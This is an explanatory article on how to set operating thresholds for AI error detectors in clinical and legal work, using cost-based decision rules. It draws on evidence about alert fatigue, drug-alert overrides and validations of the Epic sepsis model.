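# Choosing operating thresholds for AI error detectors in clinical and legal work

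## What an operating threshold is and how one can be calculated

An AI error detector is software that checks finished or ongoing work and flags items that may be wrong. The work might be a doctor's drug order, a radiology report, a chest X-ray that a radiologist has already read, or a brief to be filed in court, and it may have been done by a person or another machine. Some flags go into a list for a reviewer to check later. Others, called alerts, appear on the screen during the work. The user can correct the item or override the flag by dismissing it or leaving the work unchanged.

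An operating threshold is how suspicious an item must look before an error detector flags it. Someone has to choose this threshold because no detector separates correct items from errors perfectly. Lowering it catches more errors but also produces more false flags. In medicine and law, a missed error can injure a patient or lose a case, while every false flag takes up a professional's time and may contribute to alarm fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many alerts. Decision theory provides a short formula for the threshold, and most of the difficulty is in determining its inputs.

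### From a score to a flag

Most machine-learning detectors give each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious items. The software flags an item if its score reaches the threshold. The threshold can be changed without changing the model. Because sensitivity depends on the threshold, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) object to the phrase "the sensitivity of a model" in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It detects 98% of cancers at a threshold of 6%, but only 76% at a threshold of 50%.

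A language model that works from a prompt may give no score, in which case the wording of the prompt sets the threshold. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AI Consult, which reviews patient visits at a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The prompt defines each category of problem, gives examples of green, yellow and red responses, and requires a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A red response interrupts the clinician, a yellow one stays behind a bell icon, and green means no concern. To move the threshold, the developers rewrote the prompt. They added examples so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert, and they relaxed the standard for incomplete patient histories after early tests produced too many alerts. Rewriting the prompt serves the same purpose as moving a numerical cut-off but gives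 less control, because a new sentence may change how the model treats one kind of error and not others.

A percentage requested from the language model may not be a reliable substitute for a severity rule. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence is a separate signal from its internal probabilities, and that the tone of a prompt can inflate the stated confidence without bringing it closer to those probabilities. Someone therefore has to test a severity rule by running it on items whose errors are already known and counting what it marks red.

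### Four outcomes, and the rates that follow from them

An item with an error in it either gets a flag (a true positive) or does not (a false negative). A correct item either gets a flag (a false positive) or does not (a true negative). Take 10,000 documents of which 1% contain an error, so that there are 100 documents with errors and 9,900 correct ones. The share with errors, here 1%, is the prevalence. Suppose that the same detector can run at a lenient threshold or at a strict one:

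| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 30 |
| Correct documents flagged | 990 | 99 |
| Correct documents left alone | 8,910 | 9,801 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 41% |
| False omission rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Sensitivity, which lawyers call recall, is the share of real errors that the detector flags (90% here). Specificity is the share of correct items that it does not flag (99% here), and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity. Positive predictive value, which lawyers call precision, is the share of flags that point to a real error, and the false discovery rate is one minus positive predictive value. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged items that contain an error.

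Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from items already known to be faulty or correct, but nobody knows which an item is when the detector flags it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, therefore regard predictive values as more relevant in a clinic. A doctor who looks at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. At the lenient threshold, only one flag in twelve is right, despite 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, because the prevalence of errors is low. The detector flags 90 of the 100 faulty documents, but also 990 of the 9,900 correct ones.

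Overall accuracy does not help in choosing between the two settings, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the documents correctly, more than either the strict setting (98.7%) or the lenient one (90%).

It is more useful to compare only what changes between the two thresholds. Going from strict to lenient catches 20 more errors and adds 891 false flags, or about 45 for each extra error. The lenient threshold is better only if a missed error does more harm than about 45 false flags.

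### The cost rule

The same reasoning, applied to a single document, gives the general rule. Let p be the probability that the document contains an error, C_FN the cost of missing an error, and C_FP the cost of a false flag. If the detector stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_FN. If it raises a flag, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. A flag is the cheaper choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

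and this rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives the rule this way, following the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The rule is older in medicine. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces the first formal medical analyses to two papers by Pauker and Kassirer, from 1975 and 1980, on when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

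The threshold depends only on how many false flags it is worth accepting to catch one more error. If that number is R, the threshold is 1/(1 + R), so an R of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, an R of 9 gives 10%, and an R of 99 gives 1%. In the worked example, 911 documents lie between the strict threshold and the lenient one, and 20 of them (2.2%) contain an error. Flagging these documents is therefore worthwhile if 1/(1 + R) is below 2.2%, which means R is above about 45, the same figure as before. The average quality of all the flags is a poor guide to this decision because the lenient setting's 8% positive predictive value combines these weak flags with the much better ones that the strict setting would have raised anyway.

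Catching an error does not always undo the harm, so C_FN in the short formula has to be the harm of a missed error minus the harm that remains when the error is caught. For the ADNEX model, Wynants and colleagues measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. They assign 95 to a missed cancer, 15 to a cancer found and treated, 5 to unnecessary surgery and 0 to a healthy patient left alone. The benefit of finding a cancer is then 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Minimising the number of wrong classifications in the same data, which treats an unnecessary operation and a missed cancer as equally bad, would have put the threshold at 31%. At that threshold, the model misses 12% of the cancers instead of 2%.

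### The slope on the ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every threshold a detector could use. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the detector's scores rank faulty items above correct ones, but it does not show which threshold to use.

Costs do. With a prevalence of π, the expected cost per document is

π × (1 − sensitivity) × C_FN + (1 − π) × false-positive rate × C_FP.

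Lowering the threshold a little raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The step pays for itself as long as the saving on missed errors exceeds the extra spending on false flags, which is to say as long as the curve is steeper than

(1 − π)/π × C_FP/C_FN.

On a curve of the usual shape, steep at first and then flatter, the best threshold is where the slope has fallen to that value, which at a prevalence of 1% is 99 divided by the cost ratio. The line between the strict and lenient settings rises 0.20 over a horizontal distance of 0.09, so its slope is about 2.2. This corresponds to a cost ratio of 99 divided by 2.2, or 45, as before.

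Many published studies choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. At that threshold, the slope of the ROC curve equals 1. At 1% prevalence, this means treating one missed error as being as bad as 99 false flags, a weighting that most users of the index probably don't choose deliberately. Van Calster and colleagues reject the index because it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight and implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence.

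### Net benefit

Net benefit turns the same trade into a single number. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define it as

π × sensitivity − w × (1 − π) × false-positive rate.

π is again the prevalence, and the weight w is one divided by the cost ratio, so a false flag counts for less when a missed error matters more. Net benefit can be compared to a trader's profit, with true positives as income, false positives as expenditure, and w as the exchange rate. Every comparison includes two reference policies: flagging everything, and flagging nothing, which always has a net benefit of zero.

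For the 10,000 documents, with the result in errors caught after deduction of the false flags, the figures are:

| Cost ratio | Lenient | Strict | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −20 | 59 | −1,000 |
| 20 | 41 | 65 | −395 |
| 50 | 70 | 68 | −98 |
| 100 | 80 | 69 | 1 |

If a missed error counts as much as 9 false flags, the lenient detector is worse than no detector. If it counts as much as 50, the two settings perform about equally well. Reading every document is better than using the lenient setting only if a missed error outweighs 891 false flags. That weighting might be plausible for a fatal drug error but would be hard to defend for a misspelled case name.

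### When the rule is a capacity, a minimum or a maximum

Many organisations start from the number of people available to read flags, or from a target that sounds responsible, rather than from costs.

When staff cannot read every flag, they can catch fewer errors with a more sensitive threshold. Suppose they can read 300 flags for every 10,000 documents. The strict threshold produces 169 flags, so they read them all and find 70 errors. The lenient threshold produces 1,080 flags, and if they read 300 of those in no particular order, they find about 25 errors. The loss disappears if they can sort the flags by score and read the highest first, in which case the best use of their spare capacity is a threshold between the two. They cannot sort alerts this way when the alerts arrive one at a time during a shift.

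Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, work out the best threshold when places are limited. In their model, a flag makes a case more likely to get attention but doesn't guarantee it, and some unflagged cases also take up places. A threshold that is too high leaves places unused, while one that is too low lets weaker cases take places from stronger ones. In one example, 100 people each have a 10% chance of asking for a service, which rises to 60% if they are flagged. With 40 places it is best to flag the top 60 people, and with 10 places the top 30. Flagging just enough people to fill the places is not always best, because in the 10-place example the requests expected without any flags would already fill them.

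They then simulated a sepsis warning system with data from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. One physician assistant covered 200 patients in a shift and could check between 10 and 100 of them. Fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% or the top 40% of patients lost up to 40% of the timely sepsis treatments that the best threshold achieved. When the assistant could check no more than 30 patients, a model with an AUC of 0.806 did up to 22.8% better than one with an AUC of 0.826. The simulation assumed that the assistant had a 10% chance of checking a patient without an alert and a 60% chance with one. These figures came from consulting a clinical collaborator, so the 40% loss indicates how much capacity can matter but doesn't measure what any hospital lost.

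Net benefit needs a similar correction. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) calculate a "realized" net benefit that counts only the interventions that capacity allows. Their example is a model for admission to intensive care when three beds are free. Using surgical beds as intensive-care beds for very high-risk patients recovers part of the net benefit lost to the bed shortage, but it also raises the penalty for false positives.

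Under a minimum-sensitivity rule such as "at least 90%", the operator chooses the highest threshold that still reaches 90%, however many false flags result. In the worked example, this forces the lenient setting, which produces 45 false flags for each extra error caught. That ratio depends on how common errors are. It would be about 4 if 10% of the documents contained errors and about 450 if 0.1% did. Van Calster and colleagues concede that such a demand "seems reasonable at face value" but argue that it has no decision-analytic basis, since the same percentage can imply very different thresholds. A defender could reply that a fixed percentage is easy to state and audit, which has some value when the parties do not trust each other. Someone should still check how many false flags the rule produces for each extra error caught, because the percentage does not show this.

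Setting a maximum number of flags per shift caps the workload but lets everything else vary. If a shift brings 1,000 documents and the limit is 20 flags, the strict setting stays within the limit at about 17 flags, while the lenient setting exceeds it at 108. If the prevalence then doubles to 2%, the strict setting produces about 24 flags, and the limit excludes about four of them even though there are more errors to find.

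Some designs use two cut-offs. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which clinicians set a minimum positive predictive value for acting on high scores and a minimum negative predictive value (one minus the false omission rate) for clearing low ones. A human reader reviews every case that falls between the two cut-offs. The paper tests the method on two mammography tools with clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. When no missed cancers were allowed among the cleared cases, the tool with the lower AUC cleared 29.0% of the cases and the other cleared 16.7%. Missing no cancers in one set of cases is a demanding target, but meeting it doesn't guarantee the same result in the next set. The number of cases between the cut-offs must also stay within what the readers can review, as with any other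 flagged cases.

### Calibrated probabilities and agreed costs

The cost rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs, so the detector's score must be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the items scored 0.1 contain an error, and likewise for other values. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that someone who has only a calibrated score can do no better than apply the cost threshold directly to it.

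A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The patients' order and the AUC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that his risk is 4% and decide against a biopsy. Less extreme miscalibration occurs in practice. When Van Calster and colleagues checked ADNEX on 894 later patients, they found 23% more cancers than the model's probabilities implied. For a cost ratio of 9, the textbook threshold is 10%, but a 6% threshold had the lowest expected cost in those data.

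Calibration does not have to be perfect at every score. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out that a single threshold works as long as items above it actually exceed the critical probability and items below it fall short. But even a perfectly calibrated detector can be useless. If it gave every document in the worked example a score of 0.01, it would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish one document from another.

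If the scores are miscalibrated, the operator can fit a correction to local data, or skip the formula, add up the costs at each candidate threshold on a validation set, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. Both methods need data with enough errors. At 1% prevalence, a sample of 1,000 documents contains about ten errors, so detecting one more or one fewer changes the measured sensitivity by about ten percentage points. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost-based threshold on badly calibrated scores does not guarantee any particular error rate, and argues for letting the software abstain when it is uncertain.

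Dominitz and Manski object that if the model has the wrong form, its probabilities may stay wrong however much data it receives, and the standard threshold may then no longer be the best one. They judge each pairing of model and threshold by its maximum regret, which is the largest loss against the ideal decision in any population the planner considers possible. In their calculations, wrong models or unsuitable thresholds often did badly. But when the planner could assume that risk never falls as the observed characteristic rises, wrong models with a suitable threshold often came close to the ideal. Simple detectors may therefore do well under this assumption, but this requires choosing the threshold together with the model instead of calculating it from the cost ratio.

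The costs are harder to estimate than the probabilities. Reliable data on them are rare, as Wynants and colleagues note, and the available data may not apply to another hospital or another year. Long waiting lists, for example, make every false positive more harmful, because it delays a patient who needs the place. Clinicians from several countries also disagreed, giving Van Calster and colleagues thresholds for ovarian surgery from 5% to 40%, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5. Such disagreement need not prevent a decision. In the worked example, the strict setting is better at every ratio below about 45, so all of those clinicians could accept it. Disagreement becomes a problem when the range of ratios includes the break-even point, and it is worse when the people who read the false flags are not the people who suffer from the misses.

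### Test sets with too many errors

Developers like test sets in which errors are common, because a sample with errors at their natural rate contains few of them. Flores and colleagues observe that the data used to train medical models are often more evenly balanced than the cases seen in practice.

Suppose that half of 10,000 test documents contain an error. At the lenient threshold, 90% of the flags are then correct, compared with 8% in practice. Moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one catches 1,000 more errors and adds 450 false flags, less than half a false flag per extra error caught, which makes the lenient threshold look attractive. In the real stream of documents, the same change adds 45 false flags per extra error caught, about a hundred times as many, even though sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

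If the test set differs from practice only in the prevalence of errors, the scores are easy to correct. Flores and colleagues give a formula that amounts to multiplying the odds of each score by the odds of an error in practice and dividing by the odds of an error in the test set. A score of 0.9 from a balanced test set has odds of 9 to 1. In a stream with one faulty document for every 99 correct ones, the odds become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. The operator can instead keep the original scores and move the threshold. With a cost ratio of 45, the threshold is 0.69 on the balanced scale instead of 0.02. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example of the reverse case, in which a classifier trained on balanced data is applied to data with four times as many positives as negatives, and its threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.2. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance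 of prediction models* makes the related point that performance figures from a sample enriched with cases need reweighting before use.

The correction assumes that errors in the test set are like errors in practice, only more frequent. This may be false, for instance when the test team planted the errors. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* reports results for models that flagged the top 20% of patients by risk. Their positive predictive values were 14% and 15% in ordinary patient populations, but 64% and 49% in data with a selected mix of patients who did and did not have an attack. Sensitivity also differed, at 45% and 46% against 60% and 64%, so prevalence alone did not explain the results. The two designs had also produced different models.

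### Who sets the threshold

Several parties can control the operating threshold, sometimes more than one at once, whether or not the law requires them to disclose the resulting error rates.

- The manufacturer of a medical device can fix a threshold before sale, as the makers of both mammography tools in the comparison by Kim and colleagues had done.
- A software vendor can ship a default setting, which its customers may or may not be able to change.
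- A hospital committee can decide which alerts run throughout the hospital and how easily they appear.
- A department can adjust a detector to its own patients and to the staff it has on duty.
- A law firm can decide which flags a lawyer must resolve before a document leaves the office.
- Litigants can negotiate the recall that a search for relevant documents has to reach.
- A court can approve the figure they agree on, or impose one if they cannot agree.

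## Drug and sepsis alerts: the evidence on alarm fatigue

The calculations so far assume that somebody reads each flag and acts on the correct ones. Hospitals have decades of records we can use to test this assumption. When a doctor enters a drug order, the ordering software checks it against the patient's record and raises an alert if it finds an allergy, a risky combination, a duplicate or an unusual dose. For about a decade, many hospitals have also run software that scores patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. Doctors override most of the drug alerts, and most sepsis alerts are false.

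### Overrides and false alerts

Papers on drug alerts usually cite an override rate of 49–96%. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, take this range from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found nearly the same range, 46–96%, across 23 studies. Override rates show little sign of improving over time. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts, a rate similar to those in studies from 20 years earlier.

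Doctors may override correct alerts, so a 90% override rate doesn't mean that 90% of the alerts were false. Doctors who override a drug interaction alert often explain that they will monitor the patient, or that the patient has taken the combination before without trouble. A doctor who plans extra blood tests may agree with the alert and still leave the order as it is. Another may dismiss a correct alert by mistake, and the log records both as overrides.

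Researchers judge whether an override was appropriate by having experts read the patient's record. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a researcher extracted the records behind 300 overridden alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, a senior physician reviewed each case, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. In their review, Poly and colleagues report that only 29% of the overrides in that study were appropriate, compared with as high as 100% in other studies.

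Two of those studies, one from intensive care in 2016–2017 and one from outpatient practices in 2009–2011, show how little the override rate reveals by itself:

| Type of alert | Intensive care: overridden | Intensive care: override appropriate | Outpatients: overridden | Outpatients: override appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 84% | 83% | 77% | 92% |
| Drug interaction | 92% | 82% | 60% | 12% |
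| Kidney-related | 97% | 88% | 78% | 12% |

The outpatient doctors overrode fewer interaction alerts, but they were wrong far more often when they did. Multiplying the columns gives the share of all interaction alerts that doctors wrongly dismissed, which was about 53% for the outpatient doctors and 17% in intensive care. Some of this gap may come from the reviewers' criteria, because each research team wrote its own. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely with one another, but the teams may still have differed on which overrides were appropriate.

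*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. Prescribers there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers then reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 338 of the 496 appropriate (68%). The other 158 exposed patients to risks that included sharp falls in blood pressure, serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of serotonin activity) and heart damage. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for actual drug injuries after inappropriate overrides, and all five found more of them.

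Acceptance is an unreliable measure too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert later entered the same order again, so it counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

### More reminders, lower acceptance

Ancker and colleagues investigated why clinicians override alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records contained about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations or diabetes tests. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. For drug alerts, acceptance was below 1%.

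Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in the share of reminders clinicians accepted. An acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14% with one more reminder per visit and to about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, because acceptance was already near zero and could hardly fall.

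These comparisons between clinicians were not randomized. Clinicians with more reminders probably had more complicated patients, and the analysis could adjust for this only in part. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, not fewer, with nearly twice as many accepted for each extra drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured cause, such as patients who take many medicines. Earlier, van der Sijs and colleagues had found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. The 30% figure is therefore best treated as a plausible size for the effect, and a hospital that adds one reminder per visit may not see exactly that fall.

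After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its later appearances for the same patient, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time. Alarm fatigue could explain the difference, but so could sound judgment, since a doctor with a good reason to decline a test in March may have the same reason in June. In both cases, repeating the reminder adds work and rarely changes the decision.

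### Overload and learned distrust

One possible cause of alarm fatigue, which most of this literature calls alert fatigue, is overload, where people receive more flags than they have the time or attention to sort. Another is learned distrust, where people find that most flags are false and respond less often. Experiments with alarms in other settings have found that people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it proves right, a pattern called probability matching.

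Ancker and colleagues compared overload with a third possibility, that people get used to a familiar alert. Of the six new reminders they followed, only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak in responses and then a decline, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and the paper cites a study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The effect of repeated reminders fits distrust as well as overload, because repeats take up clinicians' attention and also lead them to expect that the alert will seldom contain new information.

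Staff who distrust alerts may not feel fatigued by them. A hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Some staff have gone further and deliberately disabled alarms, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, which reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30.

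Overload and distrust call for different thresholds. Overload depends on how many flags each person receives, including correct ones, so the operator can either raise the threshold until the number is manageable or hire more reviewers. Distrust depends on the positive predictive value, which hiring doesn't change. If four reviewers shared the 1,080 flags from the lenient detector in the earlier example, each would have fewer to read, but eleven in twelve would still be false. Adding a second, highly accurate detector would worsen overload without giving anyone a new reason for distrust. Raising the threshold usually helps with both problems, so it is hard to tell from a hospital's records which one it had.

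Few researchers try to distinguish overrides caused by alert fatigue from sensible ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences. Nobody has validated this measure yet, but it would at least avoid counting a sensible override as a sign of fatigue.

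Whether a higher threshold would help depends on why doctors override alerts. If they override every type of alert at a similar rate, fatigue is a likely cause, and fewer, more specific alerts could help. If they mishandle mainly drug-interaction alerts, the wording may not convey how serious the interactions are. A higher threshold would then leave the wording unchanged and cause more interactions to be missed.

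### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

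These counts give a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The benefit to patients was smaller still, because doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the 843 flagged patients who had it. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays flagged.

Epic objected to the threshold of 6. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the researchers had picked a value that "casts a wide net" and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use, and that the model might have helped the 183 patients. But Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* that the university's own wards used 6 and that many other institutions used 5 or 6. When another study used a threshold several points higher than most customers did, Epic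 told Becker's Hospital Review that this would make the alerts less timely. Healthcare Innovation reported that, in a sample of about 11,500 patients, use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis.

Each objection is reasonable on its own, since a low threshold produces more false flags and a high one produces later warnings. But the original model had no threshold in between that worked well. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it in two county emergency departments at a threshold of 6, which they describe as Epic's recommendation. For sepsis within six hours, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes.

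The same threshold can also produce very different workloads. Healthcare Purchasing News reported that when COVID-19 reached the 24 hospitals in the study Singh described, daily alerts at a threshold of 6 rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore rose to about 2.2 times their previous level.

### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a revised model in 2022 that customers can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 test, also led the largest evaluation of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covered 227,091 patient visits and stays at nine hospitals in four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. For a fair comparison, the researchers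 found the score at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in each system.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
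| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model outperformed the old one at all four health systems. At the same sensitivity, the old model's positive predictive value was only 7–14%. Still, between three-quarters and seven-eighths of the patients the new model flagged did not have sepsis. Oregon had the highest positive predictive value, despite a higher false-positive rate than Emory or MetroHealth, because sepsis was more common among its patients.

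The last row of the table needs explaining. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. An alert could hardly have given much warning in these cases, but the 60% figure does not cover all sepsis patients.

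The researchers chose 60% as a benchmark, but the live alerts may have run at a different level. Epic told Becker's that each organisation sets the score that triggers its alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) give the same account in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, and add that Epic recommends a score of 25 for a first evaluation. The four health systems therefore set their own thresholds, although Wong and colleagues do not say who within each system made the decision. A cut-off of 25 would have caught less than 60% of the cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three.

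Hospitals choose alert thresholds in different ways. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, before deciding whether to use it. One threshold they examined, a score of 9 chosen by the Youden method, had a sensitivity of 82%, a positive predictive value of 11% and a false-positive rate of 19%. With sepsis in 2.9% of visits, choosing that threshold implies that missing a case is about 33 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

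*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a replacement for a hospital alert that had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. To avoid alarm fatigue with the new alert, the researchers chose a cut-off that they accepted would have a sensitivity of 76%, just short of their 80% target.

Positive predictive values of 13–26% overstate how often the alerts staff see are correct, because they count each patient's stay once, while the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the value both ways for 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, using a threshold of 25 and a version of the model without local retraining. Counted by stay, 14.5% of the flags were correct, or about six false flags for each correct one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed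 within eight hours, 4% were correct, or 24 false for each correct one. The 4% figure is closer to the experience of a nurse whose trust depends on the last few alerts.

### From flags to corrected errors

A flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it. In its simplest form,

errors corrected = errors present × sensitivity × chance that the user acts on a correct flag.

A lower threshold raises sensitivity, but if it also wears down the user's response, the product can fall. Take the strict and lenient detectors from the earlier example of 10,000 documents, and suppose that reviewers using the strict one act on 80% of the correct flags:

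| Setting | Errors flagged | Chance of action | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 80% | 56 |
| Lenient, response unchanged | 90 | 80% | 72 |
| Lenient, response down by 22% | 90 | 62% | 56 |
| Lenient, response down by 30% | 90 | 56% | 50 |
| Lenient, response halved | 90 | 40% | 36 |

The lenient setting raises the number of flags from 169 to 1,080. It corrects more errors only if the extra flags reduce reviewers' response rate by less than 22%, and Ancker and colleagues associated a larger drop with a single extra reminder per visit. The drop would be larger still under probability matching, where reviewers act on flags at the rate that flags are correct. Reviewers who acted on 41% of the strict detector's flags and 8% of the lenient detector's, without being able to tell good flags from bad, would correct 29 errors under the strict setting and seven or eight under the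 lenient one. Real reviewers can usually tell some of them apart, so this is close to a worst case.

The same reasoning gives a rough limit on the number of reminders per visit. Suppose a clinician accepts 40% of reminders when there is one per visit, and that this rate falls by 30% with each additional reminder. The clinician would then accept an average of 0.56 reminders per visit with two, 0.59 with three and 0.55 with four, and the total would keep falling as more were added. The median in the New York data was 3.2 per visit. However, the calculation assumes that differences between clinicians predict how one clinician would respond to more reminders, which the data can't confirm.

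The formula's last term is the rate at which people act on correct flags, but override logs show how often they act on all flags. In the practices studied in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers accepted 40% of alerts. If all the accepted alerts were justified, and 32% of all overrides were inappropriate, as in the reviewed sample, then prescribers acted on about 68% of justified alerts. Both assumptions are doubtful, the second because the sample came from the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, but the gap between 40% and 68% shows how much an acceptance rate can understate the response to correct alerts.

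The formula also credits the detector with catching errors that people would have found without it. In the 2021 Michigan data, only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients (22%) had not already received timely antibiotics. For a fair estimate, the last term should be how much the flag increases the chance of correction. Measuring this requires a comparison group without flags, or at least a period when the detector ran silently.

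### Attempts to reduce alarm fatigue

The obvious remedy is to delete low-value alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after study by Simpao and colleagues at a children's hospital, where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. The share of alerts that pharmacists did not override doubled, from 7% to 14%. This could have happened without any change in their behaviour. If pharmacists accept 7 alerts out of 100, and the hospital deletes 50 that they always ignored, they now accept 7 out of 50. The deletions still saved time, but to show that attention improved, a study would have to count correct alerts that the pharmacists had ignored before and acted on afterwards.

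Finding alerts to delete is slow, but software can help. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Siru Liu and colleagues trained a model on two years of data to predict when staff would dismiss an alert, then used its predictions to suggest exceptions, such as not recommending breast cancer screening for hospice patients. Of 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes the hospital later made by hand, and clinicians supported another 20 in interviews. Those 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts. This figure was calculated from past data, so it doesn't show how staff would have responded to the remaining alerts. A model trained on dismissals will also learn from mistaken ones, so there is good reason to have clinicians check each suggestion.

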